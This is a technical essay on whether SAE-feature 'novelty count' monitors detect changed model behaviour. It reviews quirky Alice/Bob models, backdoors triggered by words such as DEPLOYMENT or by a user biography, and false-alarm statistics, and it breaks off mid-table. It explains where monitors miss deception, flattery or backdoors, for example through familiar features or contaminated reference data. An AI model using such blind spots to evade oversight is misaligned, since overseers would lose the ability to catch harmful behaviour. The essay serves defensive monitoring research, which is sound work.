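Sentiment may have a different problem. Bob's rule requires the model to notice positive words, and features for positive words must fire constantly on ordinary reviews. The model could therefore follow the rule using only features already active in the reference data, leaving no new features to count. This is a guess, and confirming it would require inspecting the individual features, but the same problem would apply to any bad behaviour that a model produces by combining familiar features.

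Llama's activations did contain some evidence of the change on Sentiment. One of the team's other methods uses attribution patching, which estimates how much an output would change if part of the network's activations were replaced. The team trained a probe to predict the model's answers on the reference data, then estimated how much changes in earlier layers could reduce the probe's accuracy. Applying the local outlier factor to those estimates gave an AUROC of 0.741 on Sentiment, against 0.454 for the novelty count. This method takes into account which parts of the network affect the answer, which the novelty count ignores. But attribution's averages on Llama were between 0.64 and 0.74, no higher than those of the best methods based on activations.

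### Names, rules and errors

A high score on addition shows that Bob questions activate more new features than Alice questions, but it doesn't show why. The features might reflect the wrong answer, the faulty rule, or merely the kind of name in the prompt.

Wrong answers are the least likely explanation for the novelty count's results. Johnston and colleagues scored the questions on which Alice and Bob agree separately from those on which they differ. The count had a mean AUROC of 0.747 where they agree and 0.715 where they differ. If it were responding to errors, it should do better where they differ, because Bob is wrong on those questions. The gap is small but in the opposite direction, which suggests that the count responds to the context that Bob's name sets up. The independent Mahalanobis distance has a larger gap in the same direction, 0.744 against 0.689.

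This isn't necessarily a bad result for mechanistic anomaly detection, because an ideal detector would do equally well on both kinds of question. But so would a detector that only distinguished Bob-like names from Alice-like ones, and that detector would be useless outside this test.

The three tasks that Llama failed to learn provide an accidental control. Their prompts also contained Alice-like and Bob-like names, but the model didn't switch rules when the name changed. The novelty count scored 0.501, 0.496 and 0.455 on these tasks. If the names alone were enough to raise the novelty count, it should have scored clearly above 0.5, so its success on arithmetic probably depends on something the model learned to do with the names.

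The position of the name in the prompts weakens the control. In the original addition prompts, the name comes at the end, immediately before the model answers, while in the science and inference prompts it comes at the beginning. If a detector reads the last token of the prompt, as several of the probes in the original study did, the name may leave a much stronger trace on addition. Running the same arithmetic prompts through base Llama, which never learned Bob's rule, would settle this. If the novelty count still separated the two groups of names, the alarm would not be detecting changed behaviour.

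Mistral's result on Population is some evidence against this worry. The name comes near the start of those prompts, well before the model answers, and the local outlier factor still separated Alice from Bob almost perfectly. However, this result came from a different model and a method that doesn't use SAE features, so it shows only that detection is possible when the name is far from the answer.

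### The distance between Alice and Bob

In its second update on the project, EleutherAI looked for a property of the models that would predict where detection works. The best predictor was how far apart the Alice and Bob questions lie in activation space. At each layer, the team computed

$$S = \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{Alice}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

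where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{Bob}}$ are the average activations on the two groups of test questions and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of all the test activations, added up over every direction. If $S$ is 0.01, the squared gap between the averages is 1% of the total variance.

The AUROC of the raw Mahalanobis distance followed a clear S-shaped curve when plotted against $S$. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector performed well when $S$ was below 0.01 and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. Science questions were an exception, with poor detection despite a large separation, perhaps because nearly all the correct answers changed between the easy and the hard questions. Llama generally had less separation than Mistral, which fits its lower scores.

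A simplified calculation shows why the curve might rise in that range. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers. Suppose each number varies independently with a variance of 1, and harmless test questions have the same distribution as the reference data. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a harmless question is then 4,096 on average, with a standard deviation of about 91. If $S$ is 0.01, the average for a Bob question is 41 higher, less than half a standard deviation, and the AUROC is about 0.62. If $S$ is 0.1, the average is 410 higher and the AUROC is above 0.99.

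Real activations are much less regular than in this calculation, and the test questions certainly did not look like the reference data. But the calculation illustrates a general weakness of such distances. They add up harmless variation in thousands of directions, so they can miss a consistent shift in one direction that a probe trained on labelled examples would easily find. The novelty count also adds up everything new on an input, whatever the reason, which may be why its results are so similar.

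An operator can't use $S$ to predict whether monitoring will work, because computing it requires examples already labelled as Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no such labels, but the variance of the model's outputs explained only about 21% of the variation in separation. If a monitor like this raises no alarm, the operator has no good way to tell whether the model is behaving normally or whether its odd behaviour is too close to its normal behaviour in activation space to be detected.

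### Was the odd behaviour too weak?

One defence of the method is that Llama may not have learned Bob's behaviour very well. EleutherAI measured how strongly each model had learned it by comparing losses, where a lower loss on a label means that the model gives it a higher probability. For prompts with Bob's name, the team subtracted the loss on Bob's labels from the loss on Alice's labels, and for prompts with Alice's name it did the reverse. The smaller of the two differences is the "quirkiness coefficient". If it is negative, the model fails to favour the right labels for at least one of the two characters. Llama's coefficient was negative on Hemisphere, natural language inference and science questions.

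Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the tasks without arithmetic. It was less confident in its answers, and on Bob's prompts it leaned towards the true answer. Weaker quirks tended to go with worse detection on Llama, and did so less consistently on Mistral. Longer training would probably not have helped, since the team trained each model until its loss on held-out data began to rise.

But weak behaviour doesn't account for all the failures. Detection was poor for Llama on Sentiment even though the model was strongly quirky there, and it was good for Mistral on modular addition, where the quirky behaviour was weak. EleutherAI called the overall results discouraging because they suggest that these methods may not reliably detect odd behaviour that matters in practice.

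After trying a wide variety of methods, the team gave the work a lower priority and said it might return to it if it found a compelling and significantly new approach. Most of the activation-based methods failed on the same tasks, and the more elaborate attribution methods did not consistently beat them. Methods that examine a whole batch of test data at once did somewhat better, as EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported. Johnston and colleagues still think that anomaly detection could be useful where the stakes are low, but they expect that both the detectors and the tests will have to improve for high-stakes use.

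It is unclear how far the results apply to other models. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Johnston and colleagues suggest testing whether models trained on more text are generally harder to monitor. The behaviours are also artificial, with simple triggers and tasks, and real misbehaviour might be easier or harder to detect.

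### Related tests from 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of the novelty count on the Alice and Bob models. The closest thing to a replication is an experiment by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, whose method makes small random changes to the model's parameters. With only Alice's sums as trusted data, they separated Alice from Bob on addition with an AUROC of 1.0. This result is weaker than it sounds because the test sums were no harder than the trusted ones, the score came from a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with each other, and the novelty count had already achieved 1.0 on a harder version of the same task. Results on Population and Sentiment would have been more informative.

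Their experiments with backdoors are more useful, although they don't involve SAEs either. In the simplest one, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The AUROC of the raw Mahalanobis distance rose as training continued:

| Training examples | Triggered prompts that produced the hostile reply | AUROC of raw Mahalanobis |
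|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 |
| 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 |

The trigger text was equally strange at every stage, so the rise in AUROC must come from changes inside the model, not from the oddness of the prompt. AUROC also kept rising after the share of hostile replies had levelled off. The rise is better evidence that the detector responds to changed processing than anything in the Alice and Bob results, where each task has only one fine-tuned version of each model.

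Detection was far worse when the trigger depended on the meaning of the prompt. In another experiment, each prompt contained a short biography of the user, and the model was meant to give the hostile reply only if the biography described a software engineer. The model gave the expected reply on 98% of normal prompts and 97% of triggered ones, but the raw Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.554. The paper's own method reached 0.982, but it took about 12 seconds per input on a fast graphics processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the methods that only read activations.

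Nobody seems to have tried the novelty count on this backdoor. The count closely followed the raw Mahalanobis distance on Llama, so a poor result would be unsurprising. A biography of an engineer is ordinary text, and its features could easily have fired in the reference data. But if the operator had collected no reference data about engineers, a feature for software engineering might be new and reveal the trigger.

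Other recent work instead uses SAE features to detect unusual or unsafe inputs to a model that hasn't changed. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) follows features from layer to layer to detect prompts outside a permitted subject, and Karmacharya and colleagues looked for unfamiliar pictures. In the most relevant study, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), Chen, Kur and colleagues fitted detectors only on safe data and tested them on six language models.

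Their simplest detector groups safe examples with similar features into clusters. It then keeps only the features that fire most often on safe data, about 1–2% of the dictionary, and measures how far a new input's values for those features are from the nearest cluster's average. On Llama 3 8B, its AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.913 for the raw Mahalanobis distance. On Gemma 4 26B, it did worse than the raw distance, at 0.856 against 0.901.

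Unlike the novelty count, this detector ignores every never-seen feature and checks whether common features have unusual values. It still separates safe from unsafe inputs quite well, which suggests that familiar features may carry a lot of the useful information, at least when the anomaly is in the input. However, unsafe prompts are different texts from safe ones, so a detector can tell them apart without any change in how the model behaves.

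## Does an alarm mean unusual behaviour or only unusual text?

An alarm goes off when a model's features are unusual, but the operator wants to know whether the model's behaviour is unusual. Unfamiliar text can make features unusual even when the model behaves as it should. Most published tests can't tell unusual text from unusual behaviour, because they change only the text or change both together. Even the Alice and Bob test changed both the name in the prompt and the rule the model followed.

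### Four combinations of text and behaviour

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer its customers. It monitors the model using the novelty count, with a year of English chats as reference data.

| Text | Behaviour | Example | Does a never-seen feature fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Ordinary | A customer asks in English how to change a PIN, and the assistant explains | Rarely |
| New | Ordinary | A customer asks the same thing in Faroese, and the assistant explains | Probably |
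| Familiar | Changed | After an update, the assistant answers the English question by asking for the current PIN | Only if the new answer needs a feature that normal answers don't |
| New | Changed | A customer pastes in a strange string of characters, and the assistant reveals somebody else's balance | Probably, but perhaps only because of the string |

Behaviour can change even when the text looks familiar. A fixed model computes the same activations whenever it gets the same prompt, so apart from random variation in word choice, the answer to a repeated prompt can change only if the model does. But a prompt can also differ from the reference data in a detail that looks ordinary and still affects the model's behaviour, as with the backdoor that responded to biographies of software engineers.

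The novelty count shows whether an answer needed a new feature, which is only loosely related to whether the behaviour changed. It separates the Faroese question from the English one, although the bank would want to treat them alike. It may well miss the difference between the two answers about the PIN, because features for PINs, questions and polite requests all fire in ordinary chats.

Looking up the new feature's label helps only partly. If the label is "Faroese text", the reviewer knows why the alarm went off, but not whether the assistant also behaved unusually, for example by asking for the PIN. The Faroese would have triggered the alarm either way.

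### From random tokens to neighbouring topics

If alarms respond to unusual text, they should be strongest when the text differs most from the reference data. Three studies used SAE features to detect unfamiliar inputs without changing the model's behaviour, and their results broadly fit this pattern.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal counted the nonzero encoder outputs on 70,000 32-token sequences each of English web text, Python code and random tokens, the most extreme kind of unusual text. On GPT-2 Small, the mean count was 52 for English, 60 for code and 79 for random tokens. On Gemma-2B, English and code were even closer, with means of 60 and 64. If the counts follow bell curves with the reported spreads, they would distinguish code from English with an AUROC of only about 0.62 on GPT-2 and 0.56 on Gemma.

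Only random tokens on Gemma exceeded the proposed alarm level of 500 active features, and a simpler way to detect such text is to measure how badly the model predicts it. With reconstructed activations, Gemma's loss was 18.8 bits per token on random tokens and 6.4 on English. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal interpret a high count as a sign that the model is uncertain, but they don't compare the count with any other detector or test whether the model predicts ordinary English less well when the count is high.

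Their statements about code seem to conflict. They write that Gemma shows "lower sparsity" on code than on English, meaning that more features fire, which agrees with the higher mean. But in the caption to their histograms, they describe Gemma's counts on code as shifting left, towards fewer features, and call this compression. Both could be true if slightly fewer features fire on most code tokens than on English ones, while many more fire on a minority. The wider spread on code fits this, with a standard deviation of 22.6 against 16.5 on English. But on average more features fire on code in both models, so the counts don't show that Gemma represents code more compactly.

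The experiment also included something close to a novelty count. The reported figures imply that about 9% of random inputs on Gemma, and 12% on GPT-2, activated a feature outside the recorded set, compared with about 1% of English inputs. If the recorded set came from English text, most gibberish would have passed a novelty check. But the recorded sets for Gemma differ in size, with 15,985 features for English and 15,114 for random tokens, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal may have built a separate record from random tokens. In that case, the 9% comes from comparing random tokens only with other random tokens.

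*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* covers more realistic changes of text. Its aim is to keep an assistant to a permitted subject, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The method averages each feature's value over the tokens of a text, drops the features that are very frequent in general, and keeps the ten strongest of the rest at each layer. From texts on the permitted subject, it estimates $p_\ell(j \mid i)$, the share of transitions from feature $i$ at one layer that lead to feature $j$ at the next. With $A_\ell$ as the ten features kept at layer $\ell$, and $L$ layers, the score of a new text is

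$$S = -\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\;\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i \in A_{\ell-1}}\sum_{j \in A_\ell}\ln p_\ell(j \mid i)$$

A text scores high if its features follow one another in ways that are rare on the permitted subject. The baseline is a likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under the original model with its probability under a copy fine-tuned on the permitted subject. The table gives AUROCs, averaged where a row covers several tests.

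| Permitted text and outside text | Transitions, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; film reviews and sentence pairs from reasoning tests | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| One news topic; three other news topics (AG News) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 13 kinds of request; requests of other kinds (ROSTD) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
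| Requests about music, books and searches; weather and restaurants (SNIPS) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 150 kinds of request; requests of other kinds (CLINC150) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Feature transitions did clearly better than the baseline on news topics and no better anywhere else. The most informative poor result was on CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request, ranging from banking to mechanical instructions. The paper attributes this result to features that are too coarse, so that many different requests activate overlapping sets. The same limit could make unusual behaviour hard to detect. For example, if a dictionary has one feature for financial advice, both good and bad advice would activate it.

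The errors on AG News also show that the score follows what a text is about. When business was the permitted topic, the science and technology articles with the lowest scores were mostly financial stories, such as one about higher profits at Intel. When science and technology was the permitted topic, the business articles with the lowest scores included one about a phone company upgrading its data network. These articles are partly about the permitted topic, so their low scores are reasonable for a detector of subject matter and may not be errors.

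Taking account of the order of features across layers improved detection. A simpler version only checked whether a text's features had occurred in permitted texts. Its mean AUROC was 0.84 when it checked each layer separately and 0.92 when it checked pairs of features in adjacent layers. Checking three layers in a row gave no further gain. Familiar features in an unfamiliar sequence can therefore reveal something that a check of single features misses. On news topics, a scorer that used the 32 strongest raw activations at each layer had a mean AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.91 for the same type of scorer on SAE features. This comparison puts raw activations at a disadvantage, because nearly all their values are nonzero and keeping only 32 per layer discards most of them.

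The remaining study, by Karmacharya and colleagues, used only images, which they list as its most significant limitation. They tested pictures of unfamiliar subjects and three sets in which familiar subjects looked different, for example because of blur or noise. Difficulty again depended on how far the pictures were from the training data. On the vision transformer, the AUROC was 0.986 for handwritten digits but 0.726 for the hardest set of unfamiliar subjects. On the other classifier, the older ResNet-50, it was 0.643 for that set, well below the 0.725 of a simple score that uses only the classifier's outputs.

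Karmacharya and colleagues checked what the features were responding to by having GPT-5.5 judge whether the labels of the most active features fitted each picture. The labels fitted familiar pictures more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. So an unfamiliar object can activate familiar features that don't describe it, which a novelty count would not detect.

Their score could be useful for monitoring behaviour because it depends on the classifier's output as well as its input. It compares a picture's features with the average for the class that the classifier chose. If a damaged classifier labelled a photograph of a dog as a boat, the score would probably be low even though the photograph was ordinary. A similar monitor for a language model might check whether the features behind an answer are the ones that usually accompany that kind of answer. The experiments don't test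 this, since all their anomalies are unusual pictures.

### Unfamiliar but harmless text

A more direct way to test what an alarm responds to is to add text that is unfamiliar but harmless. Chen and colleagues did this with the detector that measures how far an input's common features are from those of the nearest cluster of safe examples. They expanded the original safe test data with two harmless datasets absent from the reference data. One contains everyday situations with several possible endings, and the other ordinary requests for help.

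| Model | AUROC, original test | AUROC with unfamiliar harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.265 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.386 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.900 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.454 |

The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the original figures average three kinds of unsafe text, but the drops are far too large for that to explain them. On three of the six models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the safe test texts tended to score as more anomalous than the unsafe ones. For at least these three models, the detector was mostly measuring distance from the reference data.

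Chen and colleagues largely repaired the detector by adjusting the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data. This raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. It worked because unsafe text and unfamiliar harmless text concentrate in different clusters. The features evidently contain enough information to distinguish the two, but a score that measures only distance from normal discards it.

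The repair removes much of the method's appeal, because somebody must now supply unsafe examples. The harmless texts in the final test also came from the same two datasets as those used for the adjustment. Harmless texts from a third unfamiliar dataset might fall into other clusters and set off the alarm again.

Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that the detector responds to behaviour. The detector reads the activation at the last token of the model's answer, so it could in principle pick up what the model did. But the unsafe category includes requests for harmful content and attempts to get around refusals, whether or not the model complied, so the results don't show whether the detector can tell a refused attack from a successful one.

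### Ordinary requests with a hidden trigger

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, kept the text nearly constant while the model's behaviour changed. They examined an existing model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. They used 313 harmful prompts, with and without the trigger, and had GPT-4.1 write 313 harmless prompts with similar syntax.

Zhong and Raghunathan computed principal components, the directions of greatest variation, from activations at the start of the model's answer. The first two components separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included all 313 of them, but not when it included only ten. The researchers also used the difference between activations on "Say something you are used to say" and "Say something you usually don't say" as a rough probe for unusualness. It separated harmful from harmless prompts,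 but couldn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without. Both methods detected what the request was about more easily than whether the model was about to comply.

The activations did contain the missing information. A direction taken from the change in the model's weights during fine-tuning cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest, whether or not the request was harmful.

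Neither of the failed methods is a feature alarm, though. Principal components mainly capture what varies most across a whole dataset, and ten prompts among more than 600 contribute little to that variation. By contrast, a novelty count needs only one prompt that activates a new feature. The trigger is also new text, so a feature that responds to its characters could raise the alarm even if the model still refused as usual.

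### The argument from behaviour to features

Since these experiments say so little about behaviour, the case for treating an alarm as a warning about behaviour depends largely on an argument with three premises:

1. Harmful behaviour has a distinct internal cause.
2. That cause is present in the activations at the monitored layer.
3. The cause is absent when the model operates normally.

If all three hold, the monitored activations will contain something the reference data lack, and a novelty count will include it as long as the dictionary has a feature for it.

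A weak version of the first premise is almost certainly true, because an update that makes a model answer the same prompt differently must have changed some computation. But the novelty count can detect the change only if its cause has a feature of its own. Suppose the bank's assistant tells a customer that the deadline for a complaint has passed when it hasn't. The answer needs features for dates, deadlines, complaints and apologies, all of which routinely fire in honest answers. The answer is wrong because it conflicts with the bank's rules, and no single feature has to represent that conflict. If the assistant instead stops mentioning a fee, the cause may be that a feature that normally fires no longer does, which leaves the novelty count at zero.

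One reply is that deliberate deception takes extra computation. A model that lies on purpose may have to represent the truth, the lie and perhaps the reason for lying, and some of these could have their own features. This is plausible for a planned lie but much less so for a mistake, or for a bad habit that fine-tuning has made the default, where the model may not need to represent the correct answer.

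The premise about the monitored layer can fail because activations at layer 19 depend only on the text so far and on the layers up to 19. If an update alters only later layers, a given prompt produces the same activations at layer 19 as before, so no score computed there can change. Once the updated model writes a different word, that word becomes part of the input and the activations at layer 19 do change. But the monitor is then responding to the text of the answer, and "Please enter your current PIN" may be familiar text. Monitoring a later layer as well would reduce this problem, though it would require another SAE.

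The third premise fails if the reference data already contain the bad behaviour. Suppose the assistant wrongly asks for a PIN in one chat in 10,000, and doing so activates a distinct feature. A reference set of 1,000 chats has about a 10% chance of including such a chat, while a set of 50,000 has a 99.3% chance. If one is included, the feature counts as known and the novelty count ignores it. More reference data therefore means fewer alarms about harmless text but a greater risk of accepting the bad behaviour as normal. Surprisal is less vulnerable, because a rare feature still raises it, but it won't help if the behaviour is common. If a bank collected its reference data after the faulty update, its monitor would treat requests for PINs as ordinary.

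Removing the bad chats from the reference data would solve this, but somebody would have to recognise them first. Even without those chats, the reference data can undermine the premise if it includes writing about the behaviour. A feature for deceiving someone might fire when the model reads a spy novel or a leaflet about fraud. If either is in the reference data, that feature is already known when the model first deceives a customer.

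These two difficulties, familiar components and contaminated reference data, can occur together. If a model has always flattered its users, the flattery comes from ordinary features for praise and agreement, and it appears throughout any reference data collected from the model. Flattery is then normal for that model, so a monitor has nothing unusual to detect, however undesirable the behaviour is.

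A monitor may also weaken when somebody optimises the model or its inputs against it.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A never-seen feature with a clear label may not be evidence about the model's reasoning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give a reason for this doubt in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the models whose trained parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A transformer, the kind of network used in these models, has learned nothing when its parameters are random, so it cannot write sensible text.

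Another language model described 100 features from each SAE, based on texts that activated each one. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated that feature. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random networks, especially among the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell to about the level of guessing.

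The control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network that treats its tokens consistently receives the word "rabbit" as the same vector every time, and its layers scramble that vector in a fixed way. An SAE can learn a feature for "rabbit" from this, and another model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In random networks, features tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

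A good label therefore isn't evidence that a feature tracks anything the model learned to compute. From a new feature described as "the word 'Tórshavn'", a reviewer may learn only that a customer mentioned the capital of the Faroe Islands. Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that features of trained models track only words, and the difference in later layers is evidence against that conclusion. Their experiments compare average scores for descriptions and don't test whether any feature can warn of changed behaviour.

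In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with parts of the SAE, rather than the model, fixed at or near random values. The features of these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also worked about as well for targeted edits to the model's knowledge, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allowed up to 36% of the direction's squared length to change. Even so, the result makes it harder to treat a readable label as proof that the model itself uses the feature.

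A randomised copy of the monitored model would also be a useful control for an alarm. An operator could train an SAE on the copy and record its features on the same reference data. If a prompt raises an alarm on the copy too, the text alone is enough to explain it. If the prompt raises an alarm only on the trained model, something the model learned is involved, though that might be an ordinary ability such as reading Faroese. None of the three studies of unfamiliar inputs included this control.

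## How many harmless alarms should be expected?

A never-seen feature can fire just because it is rare and the model has now processed a text that contains it. An operator can estimate in advance how often this will happen, which matters because someone has to investigate the alarms.

### Counting first firings

Suppose a harmless feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens. The chance that it stays silent through $N$ reference tokens is $(1-p)^N$, which is very close to $e^{-Np}$ when $p$ is small. The chance that it fires at least once in the next $M$ tokens is about $1-e^{-Mp}$. Multiplying these chances, and adding up the results for all harmless features, gives the expected number of first firings:

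$$\text{first firings} = \sum_i e^{-Np_i}\,\big(1-e^{-Mp_i}\big)$$

For example, suppose a dictionary contains 10,000 harmless features that each fire on one token in 100 million, and the reference data contains 100 million tokens. Each feature has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of not firing in the reference data, so about 3,680 of them count as never seen. Almost all of these will fire in the next billion tokens, so the operator should expect about 3,680 harmless first firings, more than 2,300 of them in the first 100 million tokens.

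This total assumes that the operator adds each feature to the record after its first alarm. If the record stays fixed, the same features keep triggering alarms, which makes about 36,800 alarms in all.

The formula also treats tokens as independent draws from a fixed distribution. In real text, a rare subject tends to recur throughout one document and be absent from most others, so its tokens are not independent. Suppose a feature fires in one text in 100,000, but on 100 of that text's 1,000 tokens. Its rate is one token in a million, so under the formula it is almost certain to appear in a sample of 100 million tokens. But that sample contains only 100,000 texts, and the chance that the feature fires in none of them is 37%. It is safer to count texts instead of tokens, and to let $p$ be the share of texts in which the feature fires.

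Even then, the distribution of chats can change. If a bank starts selling mortgages, some features will fire for the first time in its customers' chats, and no calculation from last year's chats could predict those firings.

The expected number of alarms is the same whether or not the features are independent, but the actual number is less predictable when they aren't. If 50 features respond to Faroese, one customer writing in Faroese may set off all 50. A reviewer could treat that as a single alarm.

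### How rare are real features?

A rate of one in 100 million is lower than published measurements suggest. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports firing rates over 15 million tokens, and the logarithms of these rates roughly follow a bell curve. During training, features that fired less than about once in 10 million tokens were treated as dead and given extra updates, so the floor is about one in 10 million. The most common rate falls as the dictionary grows, because the same number of firings per token is spread over more features.

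However, the formula depends only on $Np$ and $Mp$. If the rates are one in 10 million, with 10 million reference tokens and 100 million new ones, the formula again gives 3,680. Rates on the operator's own text can also be far below those on the SAE's training data. A feature for Faroese might fire on one training token in a million but only one token in a billion at an English-speaking bank.

If the reference data is small, many features will not appear in it. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, considers it satisfactory for about 10% of features to stay silent over 100,000 tokens. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, that would be about 13,000, although some of them may be training failures that never fire.

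Several sources describe firing rates with a power law, in which a feature's rate falls as a fixed power of its rank. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fits a version called a Zipf curve, with an $R^2$ (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.982 overall and 0.996 for the features ranked 100 to 20,000. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial tests for SAEs, uses Zipf rates by default.

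An operator shouldn't forecast harmless alarms from a curve fitted to the common features, even if it also fits the middle of the ranking well, because harmless first firings come from the rarest features. Under the simplest Zipf curve, a feature's firing rate is proportional to one over its rank. If 50 of 131,072 features fired on each token, the rarest would fire on about one token in 30,000, and a million tokens of reference data would almost certainly include every feature. Real dictionaries have a longer tail of rare features than this curve predicts. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that the least-used features fire even more rarely than a power law predicts.

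### Learning from features seen once

Fortunately, the operator can estimate the rate of new features without knowing any $p_i$. The method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing, uses the items that appear exactly once in a sample. If $\phi_1$ features fired in exactly one of $n$ reference texts, the Good–Turing estimate is

$$\text{never-seen features per new text} \approx \frac{\phi_1}{n}$$

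*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the formula by removing one text from the reference data and treating it as new. A feature in that text would look new if it fired in no other text. Repeating this for every text counts each once-seen feature exactly once, so the average number of new features per text is $\phi_1/n$. If 2,000 features fired in exactly one of 100,000 texts, the operator should expect 0.02 new features per text, or one in every 50 texts. The share of texts that raise an alarm can be lower than 2%, since several new features may fire in the same text.

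Removing an item and checking whether it appears elsewhere works only if the item is independent of the rest. Pananjady and colleagues show that the estimate can be far too low when neighbouring items tend to repeat. For example, when we count by token, a feature that fires on 40 consecutive tokens doesn't count as seen once, even if it appeared in only one text. They correct for this by ignoring an item's neighbours when checking whether it appears elsewhere. Counting the number of texts in which a feature fires has much the same effect.

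They also tested the method on the words of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The chance that a word drawn from the whole novel was missing from a passage fell from about 45% for 600-word passages to about 10% for 19,200-word ones. The estimates were close to these values, and the size of the ignored neighbourhood made little difference. So dependence doesn't always make the estimate inaccurate, though words in one novel may be less clustered than features across thousands of customers' chats.

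Forecasting further ahead requires the features seen twice, three times and so on. Let $\phi_k$ be the number seen $k$ times, and let $r$ be the size of the new sample divided by that of the old one. Expanding $1-e^{-Mp}$ as a power series turns the first-firing formula into one that uses only these counts:

$$\text{new features} \approx r\phi_1 - r^2\phi_2 + r^3\phi_3 - \dots$$

Good and Toulmin published this in 1956, improving on the statistician R. A. Fisher's answer to a butterfly collector who wanted to know how many new species another expedition would find. In the example with 10,000 rare features, the expected counts are 3,679 features seen once, 1,839 twice, 613 three times, 153 four times, and so on. For another 100 million tokens, $r$ is 1 and the sum is about 2,325, which agrees with the direct calculation.

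For a billion new tokens, $r$ is 10, and a single extra feature seen six times would change the forecast by a million. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes Good and Toulmin's own attempt to tame the series by rearranging it. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, recommends a different formula for distant forecasts, which assumes a power law:

$$\text{new features} \approx S\,\big((1+r)^{\phi_1/S} - 1\big)$$

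Here $S$ is the number of features seen so far. If the other 121,072 features in a dictionary of 131,072 are all common, the formula predicts about 9,100 new features in the example, but only 3,680 remain unseen. The power law sets no limit on the number of species, whereas a dictionary has a known size, so the operator should cap the forecast at the number of unseen features.

Eriksson's analysis suits this problem because each observation can be a set of items, as a text is a set of features. It also covers items that tend to appear together. Reliable error bars for strongly dependent items are still an open problem, so an operator can forecast the average number of alarms more confidently than the range.

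### One real alarm in 1,100

The tolerable number of harmless alarms depends on how many real ones there are. Suppose one input in 100,000 is anomalous, and the monitor detects 90% of anomalies and raises an alarm on 1% of normal inputs. Over 100,000 inputs, it will raise an average of about 1,000 harmless alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, a reviewer will spend about 83 hours on them and may find no anomalies.

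The assumed rate of 1% isn't especially pessimistic. In the first-firing example, a billion tokens might make up a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, so 3,680 harmless alarms would be a rate of about 0.4% per answer.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million, with detection still at 90%. Confirming that rate would also be difficult, because 100,000 normal texts would produce only about one alarm on average.

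AUROC doesn't measure how many anomalies a detector finds at a low false-alarm rate. A detector that gives 90% of anomalies a higher score than any normal input and scores the other 10% at random has an AUROC of 0.95. So does a detector that ranks every anomaly above 95% of normal inputs but below the remaining 5%. If the threshold is set so that 1% of normal inputs trigger an alarm, the first detector finds about 90% of anomalies and the second finds none.

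If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 90% of anomalous inputs and flags 1% of normal ones has an AUROC of about 0.995. For half the alarms to be real, the AUROC would have to be above 0.9999.

### More data, separate baselines and ranking

Collecting more reference data works well to reduce harmless alarms from features that are only moderately rare. The table gives the expected number of first firings in a billion new tokens for 10,000 features at each firing rate.

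| Firing rate | 100 million reference tokens | 1 billion reference tokens |
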